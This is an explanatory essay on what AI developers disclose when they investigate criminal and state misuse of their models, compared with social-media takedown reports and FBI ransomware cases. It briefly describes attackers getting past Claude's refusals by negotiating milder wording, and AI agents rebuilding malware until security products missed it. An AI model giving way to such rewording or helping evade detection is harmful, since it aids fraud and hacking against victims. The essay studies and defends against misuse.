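# What AI developers should reveal while investigating malicious use of their models

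## How a misuse investigation works and who can be told

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their AI models as online services that almost anyone can join. Most people use them for ordinary work, but some use them to run scams, break into computers, write propaganda under false names or plan violence. Both companies employ investigators to find these users and shut them out. Security specialists use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that uses a service to do harm, whether for money, for politics or on a government's orders. An investigator who has found a threat actor has information that other people urgently need, including someone about to lose their savings, a company with an intruder in its network, the police and sometimes a country's voters. The threat actor would also like to know how much the investigator has found.

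The companies inform the public mostly through threat reports, which describe misuse that a company found and stopped. OpenAI's series began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), on five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI had tracked the groups with Microsoft's help and closed their accounts. It promised to keep the public informed about such groups "when warranted", which left it to decide when to do so. In May, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), on attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In October, it reported in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that it had stopped more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January.

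Anthropic published its own reports in March, August and November 2025, the last on a Chinese espionage campaign. During 2026 OpenAI moved towards shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. These included a scam network in Cambodia in July and, in October, the Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). In September, by contrast, Anthropic published a very long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on eight months of cases in seven areas from hacking to weapons.

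Misuse became more serious over those two and a half years. In February 2024 OpenAI judged that its models gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". By September 2026 Anthropic was describing an espionage group, probably Russian, whose AI agents did most of the work of attacking Ukrainian and European governments.

Even so, the reports cover a small fraction of the cases the companies act on. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from the 1.45 million it reported in January for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). Many of those bans have nothing to do with crime, since users under 18 and users in unsupported countries also lose their accounts. But it follows that companies make nearly every decision about whom to tell out of public view. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases to publish.

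### From the first lead to the ban

On a page called *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic lists six steps in its investigations: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share.

Software flags some suspicious use automatically, and Anthropic also gets leads from its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Some investigations start because another organization chose to disclose what it knew. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking propagandist at work in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI began investigating an account that was producing pro-Russian articles about Africa after Meta, the owner of Facebook, passed it a lead.

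Investigators then read the account's activity, including what the user typed, the files the user uploaded and what the model wrote back. They also have account data, such as the customer's email address or phone number, network addresses, times of use and, for paying users, billing details. *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (Business Today, April 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun asking some users for government identity documents.

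Some malicious users reveal who they are to a chatbot. A worker in one scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from) to reach Claude, then named their own institutions and roles in conversation. But most requests are less revealing. A request to translate an email or fix a bug could come from anyone, so OpenAI's investigators focus on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

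Account data can also identify the wrong person. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret string used to identify and bill the customer. Anthropic described a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the attack traffic with the real owner's. In such a case, the account holder is a victim who needs a warning, and a ban with no explanation would punish them.

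A social media site usually first sees a propaganda campaign when the posts are already circulating. An AI company may see it earlier, while the people behind it are still choosing targets and drafting text. OpenAI calls this an intermediate position, between "upstream" firms that supply email and internet access and "downstream" ones that distribute the finished product. This advantage ends when the material leaves the AI company's service. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

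OpenAI's February 2026 report describes users, probably based in China, who had ChatGPT draft flattering emails to American state officials and policy analysts, offering paid consulting work on behalf of a firm called Nimbus Hub. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit informants, but it could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails or whether any recipient had replied. It could tell one of those officials that someone had drafted an email to them, but not whether they were in danger. In scam cases, its main evidence of losses is what the scammers typed about their own takings, which they may well exaggerate to their bosses. An AI company can therefore know a plan in great detail but know very little about any resulting harm.

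Attribution is a judgement, with a stated confidence, about who is behind an operation. It often rests on small clues. Nimbus Hub claimed to be in Hong Kong, but its supposed staff wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland and worked mainland office hours. That is decent evidence of which country they were in, but poor evidence of who employed them. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), OpenAI judged that one group of users was probably serving the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but said it could not establish which institution they belonged to. Two months later, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI tied ChatGPT users in Russia to the promotion of a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute. A handful of real people in Israel also seemed to have represented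 the institute at conferences, and OpenAI declined to say how they were connected to the Russians. That restraint seems right to me, because those people may have been either complicit or duped, and a published accusation is hard to take back.

Disruption means stopping or hindering an operation, usually by banning the accounts. Investigators then use the findings to improve the company's automatic detection, and share them outside the company when they think it relevant. Sharing comes last on Anthropic's list, but it can lead to new detections elsewhere. In August 2024 Microsoft published a set of web domains that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used them to find related ChatGPT accounts, saw that the same people were also writing posts for X and Instagram, and told other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign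 aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly connected to the operation before.

### What a ban gives away

Banned users learn that somebody noticed their activity, even if the company says nothing. A careful operator can also use the date of the ban to guess which activity may have given them away, and one who loses seven of ten accounts knows which three the investigators missed. Investigators use the term "tipping off" for letting suspects learn that they are under investigation, which gives them a chance to flee, destroy evidence or change their methods.

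Suspects do act on signs that they have been detected. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news for a political party had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, it said it expected the people behind the operation to open more. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called Stop News. A year later, it was again banning accounts from the operation, whose operators were by then also using other companies' tools to make videos (*Operation "Stop News"*, 2025). A refusal can also lead a user to continue by other means. After ChatGPT refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

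However, after OpenAI cut off a network it called A2Z in mid-2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed quiet through the European, British and French elections. This is about the best result a ban can have, but it is less conclusive than it looks because OpenAI could only watch the accounts it already knew about.

The alternative is to leave the account open and keep watching, which may reveal accomplices and victims but lets the harm continue. Hacking may happen too quickly for this. Anthropic followed one criminal group as it went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

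Companies also ban innocent people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Wrongly banned users need to know the reason for a ban to contest it, but the same explanation would help guilty users avoid detection.

### Who can be told

Suspects are therefore one audience, whether or not the company means to address them. The other four are victims, other companies, the authorities and the public.

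Victim notification means privately telling people that someone has targeted or harmed them. It is often difficult. OpenAI has described scammers who paste their targets' messages into ChatGPT and ask it to carry on the conversation in character, so the company may have a victim's messages but no name or address. A warning can also look like another scam. One network that OpenAI banned posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre to steal from people who had already lost money to fraud. Anyone targeted this way would be right to distrust an unexpected message about their losses, which is a reason to send the warning through a bank or messaging service they already use.

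Hacking victims are easier to identify, but a single breach may affect both a company and its customers. Attackers whom Anthropic connected to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider. Anthropic said it had contacted victims of the group, but did not say whether that meant the provider, its customers or both.

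Other companies receive account details or technical traces through signal sharing, which is private. They need this information because threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI observed when it announced its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The activity can also involve more than one AI developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described Chinese actors who appeared to use, or try to use, models from OpenAI and another American lab.

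A company can pass information about a user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a referral. Governments can also demand data, on terms set by law. A US agency can ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but Anthropic notes that this does not by itself require the company to hand anything over. US law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. There is no comparable reporting routine for most of the cases in threat reports.

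Threat reports are public, so suspects can read them too. OpenAI says it publishes its reports to help industry, governments, civil society and the public spot and disrupt attempts at malicious use.

### What there is to tell

Who should be told depends on what the developer would reveal. Revealing that an operation exists carries the least risk, since the suspect learns almost nothing new from it once the accounts are gone. Saying who is behind it is riskier, because the developer may be wrong and a named government or company will respond. Naming the targets can help or hurt them. Anthropic named ShinyHunters but called the victims "an airline", "an energy company" and "a technology provider". A hacked company may not have told its own customers yet, and naming it would attract other criminals.

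Other defenders most want to read about how the operation works, and copycats want that information too. Anthropic described in some detail how a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to hunt for unknown flaws in a major security product. It sensibly left out the product's name, since other attackers could have looked for the same flaws.

Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as internet addresses, domains or file fingerprints, that let others spot the same attacker. They are the most directly useful thing a company can share, but they become outdated. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Sharing the traces privately helps only a little, because the attackers find out as soon as defenders start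 using them.

Companies reveal least about how they detected the misuse. Anthropic usually says it identified an account through "our internal detections", and gives more detail when an outside group supplied the tip. Publishing detection methods could help others evade them, but without those details, outsiders can't judge how good the detection is or how long an operation ran before anyone noticed.

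This overlaps with the last kind of information, the company's own failures. Anthropic has admitted some of these. It reported that when Claude refused requests from the builders of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, they negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same thing. Such admissions help other developers fix the same weakness, but they also embarrass the company and show other users what to try. When a company doesn't disclose a failure, it is hard to tell from outside whether it is avoiding embarrassment or trying not to help other misusers.

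### Aims that conflict

A company in this position is trying to warn the public, protect the victims and avoid tipping off the suspect, and any two of these aims can conflict. A public warning needs enough detail for people to recognise the scheme, but the people running it will read the same detail and change their methods. Telling victims quickly protects them best, but the police may want the suspect left undisturbed until they have evidence or an arrest. Holding back a public warning can protect a victim whose attacker is still inside their network, but it can also leave many others exposed to the same trick.

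User privacy is a further constraint. Investigators read private conversations, some of which turn out to be innocent, and the malicious ones contain other people's personal details. The users who drafted the Nimbus Hub emails uploaded screenshots of a real American's LinkedIn profile. Another network had ChatGPT write daily status reports on the victims of its romance scam, estimating how much money the scammers could still extract from each. In February 2026, OpenAI published one of these reports with parts blacked out, which showed readers how the scam worked while protecting the victims' privacy. OpenAI did not say whether anyone had warned the victims.

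## Facebook and Twitter after the Russian campaign of 2016

Social media companies had to decide what to reveal about covert campaigns several years before AI developers did. The threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic follow a pattern that Facebook worked out after the American presidential election of 2016. Russia interfered in that election in two ways. Hackers from its military intelligence service, known to security firms as APT28, stole Democrats' emails and used invented personas to pass them to journalists. Meanwhile the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media and buy advertisements there. Facebook noticed the hackers before the vote but did not find the advertisements until the following summer.

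### What Facebook knew and what it published

Facebook's security team first spotted Russian activity in March 2016, according to Axios' *An Ugly Truth* (2021), a preview of a book by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Frenkel told PBS that a member of the team had noticed known Russian operatives looking around accounts on the site. In its *New York Times Update* (2018), a reply to a critical investigation by the newspaper, Facebook denied having been slow to investigate and pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told Congress about accounts linked to APT28 that the company found and closed before the election. Facebook told the FBI about the hackers in 2016 but did not tell the public. On 9 December, a month after the vote, Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, got a briefing on what the security team knew.

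*Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), published on 27 April 2017, was the first public account of the problem from inside the company. Alex Stamos was Facebook's chief security officer, and the other two worked on his threat intelligence team. The paper described how thieves had taken private data from systems outside Facebook, set up websites to host it and created personas to draw attention to it. A separate set of fake accounts had pushed related themes. The paper estimated that the reach of all this activity was less than 0.1 per cent of the reach of political content on Facebook in the last months of 2016.

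That estimate could only cover accounts that Facebook had already found, and the company had not yet found the advertisements. Six months later, it told Congress that as many as 126 million Americans might have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts. Both figures may be right, since they measure different things, but readers of the first would not have expected the second.

The paper does not name Russia. Weedon and her colleagues wrote that Facebook could not make a "definitive attribution" and that its data "does not contradict" the one by the US Director of National Intelligence that January. Readers had to follow a footnote link to the intelligence report to learn which country they meant.

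In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that an earlier draft had been more direct about Russia. According to a summary of the story in *Facebook Reportedly Cut Russia References From April Election Report* (Huddleston, 2017), Facebook shortened the paper by several pages after its lawyers and policy staff advised against mentioning Russia. In The Hill's *Facebook took out Russia references in election meddling paper*, a spokesperson responded that the company had not been in a position to know for sure who was responsible. A year later Facebook gave a different reason, that the intelligence director was best placed to determine the source.

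Caution about attribution does little to explain why Facebook didn't name Russia, though it is often a good reason for silence. The US government had already publicly accused Russia, so naming the country would not have tipped anyone off, and Facebook could have presented the finding as the government's. Its own staff had also linked some of the accounts to APT28. The omission may have been sincere, but its benefit to the company is easier to see than any benefit to an investigation.

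On 20 July 2017 Facebook was still saying it had seen no evidence of Russians buying ads to influence the election, according to Silicon Republic's *From bots to George Soros* (2017). On 6 September Stamos (2017) announced that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on about 3,000 ads. Most of the ads dealt with divisive subjects such as immigration and gun rights, without mentioning the election or a candidate. The spending ran from June 2015 to May 2017, so the operation was still buying ads when Facebook published its April paper.

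Stamos said that Facebook had given its findings to the American authorities. He did not publish the ads or name the Internet Research Agency, and Facebook did not contact the people who had seen the ads. The company gave the ads to Congress within weeks. Late in the year it set up a page where users could check whether they had followed the agency's accounts, but this helped only people who thought to look. After leaving Facebook, Stamos wrote in the Washington Post that it should have responded sooner and been more open in its disclosures.

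### Twitter tells its users

On 19 January 2018, Twitter said it would email 677,775 users who had followed one of the Russian accounts or engaged with its posts during the election (Axios, 2018). On 31 January, it raised the number to about 1.4 million (Twitter, 2018). The larger number included people who had opted out of Twitter's emails and might have missed the first notice, according to Fortune (2018).

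Twitter's notices went only to people in the United States with a working email address, and left out anyone who had read the posts without following, liking or retweeting. They came fourteen months after the vote, when Twitter had already suspended the accounts and so removed their posts from the site. Recipients learned that they had dealt with a propaganda operation but could not look back at what it had shown them. Unlike someone in the middle of a scam, they had nothing left to protect, and could at best be warier next time.

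Twitter linked about 3,800 accounts to the Internet Research Agency but later tied 228 of them, roughly 6 per cent, to Venezuela instead. Some recipients had presumably been told about Russian propaganda because of a Venezuelan account. The mistake did limited damage because the accounts were anonymous and Twitter had described them as "potentially connected" to the agency. The same error rate would be much harder to excuse in a report that named people or firms.

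In October 2018 Twitter released everything the Russian accounts had posted, along with the output of 770 accounts that it thought came from Iran. The archive held more than ten million tweets, some from as far back as 2009. Twitter gave a few specialists early access and then let anyone download it, so that outsiders could study the operations. One of the first results was *#TrollTracker*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It found that the operations had had little impact outside the United States. Twitter, which was under investigation by Congress, could not have expected people to believe that conclusion if it had reached it alone. *Information operations on Twitter* (Roth, 2019) reported that thousands of researchers had downloaded the data. By 2021 Twitter had published 37 datasets covering 17 countries and more than 200 million tweets.

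This was possible because the tweets were already public. An AI company mostly holds private conversations, so it cannot simply publish an operator's account history. It could more easily release the articles and posts that the operator published elsewhere.

### Meta's routine

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, developed a standard procedure for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people about who is behind them. Its investigators study a network quietly until they understand it, then remove all of it at once, share their findings with other companies and finally publish them. Meta says on its *Security* page that it has reported removing more than 200 networks since 2017.

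Facebook's *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018) explains why the company investigates quietly. Removing accounts too early makes it harder to learn how the operators work and how far the network extends. It also makes it harder to coordinate with police, who may have their own investigation and reasons for wanting silence. Facebook said it had investigated some campaigns for many months for these reasons.

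Facebook moved faster when harm was close. In July 2018 investigators found fake accounts promoting a protest in Washington against a far-right rally planned for 10 to 12 August. The same people had organised the rally in Charlottesville a year earlier, where a woman was killed. Facebook took down the protest's event page and told the 2,600 users who had shown interest in it, Good Morning America reported. It announced the case before it knew who was responsible. That October, Facebook (2018) removed 82 Iranian accounts, Pages and groups about a week after first noticing them. Its investigation was unfinished, and the midterm elections were eleven days away.

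Publication can also expose the people an operation has fooled. The July removals included a dormant group that Russian operators had created and that had about 4,000 members. Facebook (2018) said it removed the group before the Atlantic Council published its analysis, to protect the members' privacy.

According to Meta, removing a whole network at once makes it harder for the operators to return, because they have no surviving accounts to rebuild from. But every account stays up until investigators have finished mapping the network. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, described a worse delay in an internal memo that BuzzFeed News reported on that September. She had found thousands of fake accounts and Pages boosting the president of Honduras. Facebook took nine months to act, and the operators were back within two weeks. Zhang blamed the company for putting the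 United States and western Europe first. In a podcast from Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the hosts Evelyn Douek and Quinta Jurecic questioned Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, about similar reports that the company was slower to act outside the United States. Outsiders cannot tell whether investigators are still mapping a network or nobody has started investigating it.

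Meta shares its findings with other companies, because few operators keep to one platform, and lets outside researchers see some of its evidence before it publishes. On 13 June 2022 it gave the Stanford Internet Observatory part of a network that it had traced to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm, and it announced the removal on 4 August. Meta also receives information from others. *Hoodwinked* (2020), a review by the London think tank ISD of the 78 networks that Facebook removed between July 2018 and July 2020, found that outside tips had prompted or helped almost a third of the removals. The tips came from journalists, trusted partners, police and other social media companies. This is the best evidence that sharing works, since many of those networks might otherwise have lasted longer. Sharing also adds a risk that one partner will act first and alert the operators on every other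 platform.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, says the company makes its findings public to help industry, governments and civil society understand the threats, and to hold the people behind them to account by exposing their operations in detail. Meta also posts indicators of compromise on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where any defender can use them.

There is good evidence for the first of these benefits. In August 2026, Meta and OpenAI both described the International Burke Institute, the sham think tank promoted from Russia. OpenAI could describe the people using ChatGPT, while Meta could see that the operation had spent about $6,400 on advertising and attracted only about 200 followers on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Together, the reports show how the operators worked and how badly they did.

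The evidence on accountability is weaker. In 2022 Meta publicly linked a Russian company, the Social Design Agency, to Doppelganger, a long-running campaign known for imitating the websites of real newspapers. In 2026 Meta was still removing the agency's networks. Meta says that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them". It argues that the pressure lowers the campaigns' quality and reach, and says it usually blocks Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them. These claims are plausible, but Meta is judging its own work, and exposure is only one part of the pressure.

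Publishing details of an influence operation can even help its operators. Columbia Journalism Review discussed what Facebook calls "perception hacking", in which propagandists exploit the fear of influence operations to look more powerful than they are. Just before the 2018 midterms, a website claiming to represent the Internet Research Agency boasted that it could sway the result. Meta's practice of reporting follower counts is a sensible response, because the counts are often tiny.

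The reports also let Meta control how its enforcement is described. Douek has argued that the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is so loose that outsiders cannot tell why the company removes one network and tolerates another. Meta also has a financial interest in the subject. ISD calculated that Facebook had earned more than $23 million in advertising revenue from the networks it removed in those two years. To its credit, Meta publishes what each network spent on ads, which lets outsiders calculate such totals.

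### Warning the targets of state hackers

Most people who saw Russian posts in 2016 faced no personal danger, unlike people whose accounts a government is trying to break into. Google and Facebook send private warnings to those targets.

Since 2012, Google has warned users when it believes that government-backed attackers have targeted them, even if it blocked the attempt. In October 2021 it warned roughly 14,000 Gmail users of a single phishing campaign by APT28 and said it had blocked the emails. Google delays these warnings and sends them in batches to everyone who may be at risk, so that attackers cannot use the timing to work out its defences. For instance, an attacker could include their own account among the targets. If a warning arrived an hour after a particular email, the attacker would know that Google had caught that email and could change the next one. A later batch that covers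 several campaigns gives attackers much less information.

The delay does the user little harm if Google has already stopped the attack. It would be much harder to justify if the attacker were in the account reading messages. In that case, the company should secure the account before worrying about its detection methods.

Facebook introduced similar warnings in 2015 and told users that it often would not explain how it had identified the attackers. Weedon and colleagues described how, by 2017, it was also warning some people before anyone had attacked them, if the behaviour of a particular group of attackers suggested that they might be targeted. Each warning came with advice suited to the threat. Such advice can be useful without revealing much, since people can turn on stronger login protection without knowing who is targeting them or how Facebook found out.

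WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was more open in a recent case. Meta reported that an Italian spyware company, ASIGINT, had distributed a fake version of the app for iPhones. WhatsApp identified around 200 people, mostly in Italy, who had probably installed it. It logged them out, warned them of the danger and urged them to delete the fake app. It then sent ASIGINT a legal demand and named the company in its report. ASIGINT would have noticed the logouts anyway, and delaying the warning would have left spyware on people's phones for longer.

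### What European law makes a company tell the suspect

None of these practices covers what to tell a person who loses an account. European Union law covers part of this. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most services since February 2024, applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. These services must send a user a statement of reasons when they remove the user's content, make it less visible, cut off payments or close the account because the content is illegal or breaks their rules.

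The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that the user broke, whether the company used automated tools, and how the user can appeal. The user must receive it by the time the restriction takes effect. The article does not require a company to warn someone while it is still investigating, so it does not prevent the quiet phase of Meta's routine.

A company does not have to send a statement to users whose contact details it lacks, or to people who spread deceptive commercial material in bulk, mainly spammers. The article also does not apply when a court or authority has ordered the removal, because a separate rule covers those orders and lets the authority decide when the user is told. There is no general exception for security investigations, so a state propagandist who gave a working email address seems entitled to a statement, since they are not selling anything.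 But the statement need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which should let a company name the rule the user broke without describing the signal that exposed them.

It is unclear whether Article 17 covers chatbots. EU lawmakers adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote it with websites and social networks in mind. Chatbot services store users' conversations and uploaded files, and some let people publish customised chatbots or share conversations by link, which looks a lot like hosting. But their main product is text that the company's own model writes. ChatGPT's search feature has enough European users that the stricter rules for very large search engines might apply, but those rules are separate from Article 17. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, an AI company that bans a European user without giving a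 reason is taking a legal risk.

### Who still publishes

Meta still publishes threat reports, though less often. Its list shows one for almost every quarter until early 2025, then a single report for the second and third quarters. Meta then moved to two a year. The 2026 reports came out in March and August. The August report covers work done mainly in the first half of the year, including the removal of networks that targeted Hungary's election, so Meta's account of them came months after the vote. Google published a report in February 2026 on how state-backed hackers were using Gemini, its AI model. Its threat analysts have also for years issued short bulletins on the influence operations they remove from YouTube and other services.

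Twitter's archive stopped growing after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut most of its staff. The company, now called X, still publishes the transparency reports that the Digital Services Act requires. These reports give the number of posts and accounts it has acted against but do not describe the operations behind them.

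## Police silence in the Kaseya and Hive ransomware cases

Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a digital key, which the attackers offer to sell. Police investigating ransomware gangs face the same choice as Facebook's investigators did, between acting at once and watching quietly, but police sometimes have the key, which victims need more than a warning. In the Kaseya case, in July 2021, the FBI had a key that could unlock the files of hundreds of businesses, but kept it from them for almost three weeks while it planned an operation against the hackers. A year later, after getting inside the Hive gang's systems, the FBI began giving victims keys immediately and asked them to keep quiet.

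### The key to Kaseya's files

Kaseya, a software company in Florida, makes a program that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021 REvil, a gang based in Russia, used the program to spread ransomware. The attack reached fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers, but many of those were IT firms with clients of their own. In total it hit between 800 and 1,500 businesses around the world, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021). CyberScoop listed schools in New Zealand, a Swedish grocery chain and two Maryland towns among the victims. REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock every victim's files.

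The FBI got that key by breaking into REvil's servers. The victims did not learn this until 21 September, when the Washington Post reported it. According to CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*, which summarised the Post's story, the FBI was planning an operation to disrupt REvil and did not want to tip the gang off. The operation never took place. REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, apparently without American government help. The FBI gave Kaseya the key on 21 July, 19 days after the attack, and Kaseya released a working tool the next day.

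The fear of tipping off REvil explains the first eleven days of the FBI's silence better than the last eight. Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021) described the reasons for those last eight days as still unknown. The FBI may have expected the gang to return, which it did in September. In October, Reuters reported that REvil had restored its sites from backups without realising that police already controlled some of the systems in them. The FBI and its foreign partners used that control to force the gang offline again.

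The access the FBI protected in July was still useful in October, which is the best argument for delaying the release of the decryption key. But by then the key had been public for three months, and REvil had not worked out where it came from. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported in September that a REvil representative blamed the leak on a colleague who had clicked the wrong button. An earlier release, while the gang was still active, would have attracted more suspicion. Even so, the FBI may have overestimated how much releasing the key would reveal.

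Nobody has worked out what the delay cost. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* (2021) that analysts estimated an earlier release could have saved millions of dollars in recovery costs. He added that a government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared, which would have made waiting seem less harmful. James Comer, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, later spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars, more than REvil had demanded, but gave no basis for the figure.

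The attack hit about 120 customers of one IT firm, JustTech, according to MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key As Some MSPs Suffered Encryption*. Its owner, Joshua Justice, told Channel Futures that his staff started wiping devices and restoring backups within an hour because they didn't know whether a key would ever be available. Many other firms must have made the same decision. A key is of little use to someone who has already erased the scrambled files, although John Hammond of the security company Huntress told CyberScoop that it could still recover data that had not restored properly. Kaseya did not know how many of its affected customers had managed to use the key when the Post asked, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*. The key was probably most useful in the first few days, when IT firms were still deciding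 whether to rebuild.

### How the FBI defended the delay

On the day the Post's story appeared, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing, where the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked him to explain. Wray said that the FBI shares technical information with defenders without waiting for its investigations to finish, but that keys need a lot of testing and engineering first. He added that agencies made these decisions together and aimed to help the most people. When Peters asked whether the key had not been ready, Wray said that Justice Department policy prevented him from discussing a specific investigation.

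At a House hearing that week, Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, questioned how the FBI balanced this aim with its responsibility to victims, SC Media reported. On 29 September Comer and Carolyn Maloney, the Democrat who chaired the Oversight Committee, wrote to Wray asking for a briefing. Seven weeks later Comer said they had never received one.

Wray's refusal to discuss the case in September had a justification the senators could not have known. In August, prosecutors had secretly charged a Ukrainian, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, with the Kaseya attack, and he was still free. Polish police arrested him on 8 October as he crossed the border from Ukraine. The Justice Department announced the arrest in November and said it had also seized $6.1 million from a Russian accused of about 3,000 other attacks. Wray presented the outcome as a success because the FBI had both unlocked the data and put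 criminals out of action.

But the arrest does little to justify the delay in July. Prosecutors filed the charges three weeks after Kaseya got the key. CRN's *Kaseya Ransomware* reports that Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, credited Kaseya with helping investigators follow the trail to Vasinskyi by giving the FBI information almost immediately.

The FBI's fullest defence of the delay came on 16 November, at the hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *Cracking Down on Ransomware* (2021). Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's cyber division, compared the decision to treating a relative's disease. He said most people would accept some discomfort for a slower treatment that got rid of the disease completely. He also said the FBI had repeatedly tested the unlocking software because criminals had written it and it might open new back doors into American networks. Comer asked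 whether the FBI had estimated what the delay would cost the victims, and Vorndran said he was not prepared to answer that day.

Vorndran's concern about back doors was reasonable, but it is hard to believe that testing took almost three weeks. Sims reported in *The FBI withheld a decryption key for weeks to run an operation* that Emsisoft, the New Zealand security firm that built the tool Kaseya released, said it had tested the key in under ten minutes. Emsisoft put the key into its own program to avoid using the criminals' software.

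Chris Inglis, the White House's national cyber director, gave a better argument at the same hearing. If the FBI had acted at the first opportunity, he said, the criminals might have realised what it knew and escaped, keeping their access to other companies they had not yet attacked. If it waited too long, there would be too many victims. He said the right moment lay somewhere "between zero and infinity", which is true but would justify almost any delay. Inglis's office did not exist when the FBI made the decision, so he was relying on the records, which he said showed that the agencies had discussed the matter thoroughly and agreed.

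### Hive: telling the victims and hiding it from the gang

Hive rented its ransomware to criminals known as affiliates, who broke into networks, copied the data, encrypted the files and took a share of the ransom. They threatened to publish the stolen data, so even a victim with good backups had a reason to pay. Justin Crenshaw, who supervised the FBI's investigation, said in the American Hospital Association's *Hacking the Hackers* that the FBI knew of more than 1,300 victims. At least 600 were in the United States, and over 100 of those were hospitals or other health care providers.

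In late July 2022 the FBI's Tampa office secretly gained access to Hive's control panel. Bryan Smith, a section chief in the FBI's cybercrime operations, told The Record (*Knocking down Hive*, 2023) that nobody knew whether the access would last an hour or a week, so the team immediately started making decryption keys and sending them to previous victims. The FBI then stayed in the system and made a new key each time Hive encrypted a victim's files. By January 2023 it had provided more than 300 keys to victims under attack and about 1,000 to earlier ones.

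The FBI seized Hive's servers and websites on the night of 25 January and announced the operation the next day. According to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), the FBI had already helped a Texas school district avoid a $5 million ransom, a Louisiana hospital $3 million and a food services company $10 million. Agents had also noticed the early stages of an attack on a university and warned it in time to remove the intruders before they encrypted any data.

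Officials said the operation had prevented about $130 million in ransom payments. That is probably too high, because the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023) describes the sum as ransom that Hive had demanded. Hive had collected a little over $100 million from all its victims, so many of the 300 would presumably have paid less than it demanded or nothing at all. But Smith called the figure very conservative because it left out legal fees, the cost of specialists and other damage from the attacks.

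Crenshaw explained how more than a thousand organisations could learn about a secret operation without giving it away. Agents first gave each victim advice and indicators of compromise. They then explained that the victim had to hide both the key and that it came from the FBI, so that the FBI could go on helping others. After that, they provided the key and helped the victim use it. Once the files were back, they asked for any new traces the victim had found, which helped the investigation.

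FBI offices across the United States delivered the keys to victims in 48 states, and agents posted to embassies did the same abroad. The gang had little reason to notice, because the FBI generated keys the same way Hive's affiliates did, and a victim who stopped negotiating would have looked much like one who had restored from backups. Crenshaw admitted that the access had lasted longer than the FBI expected.

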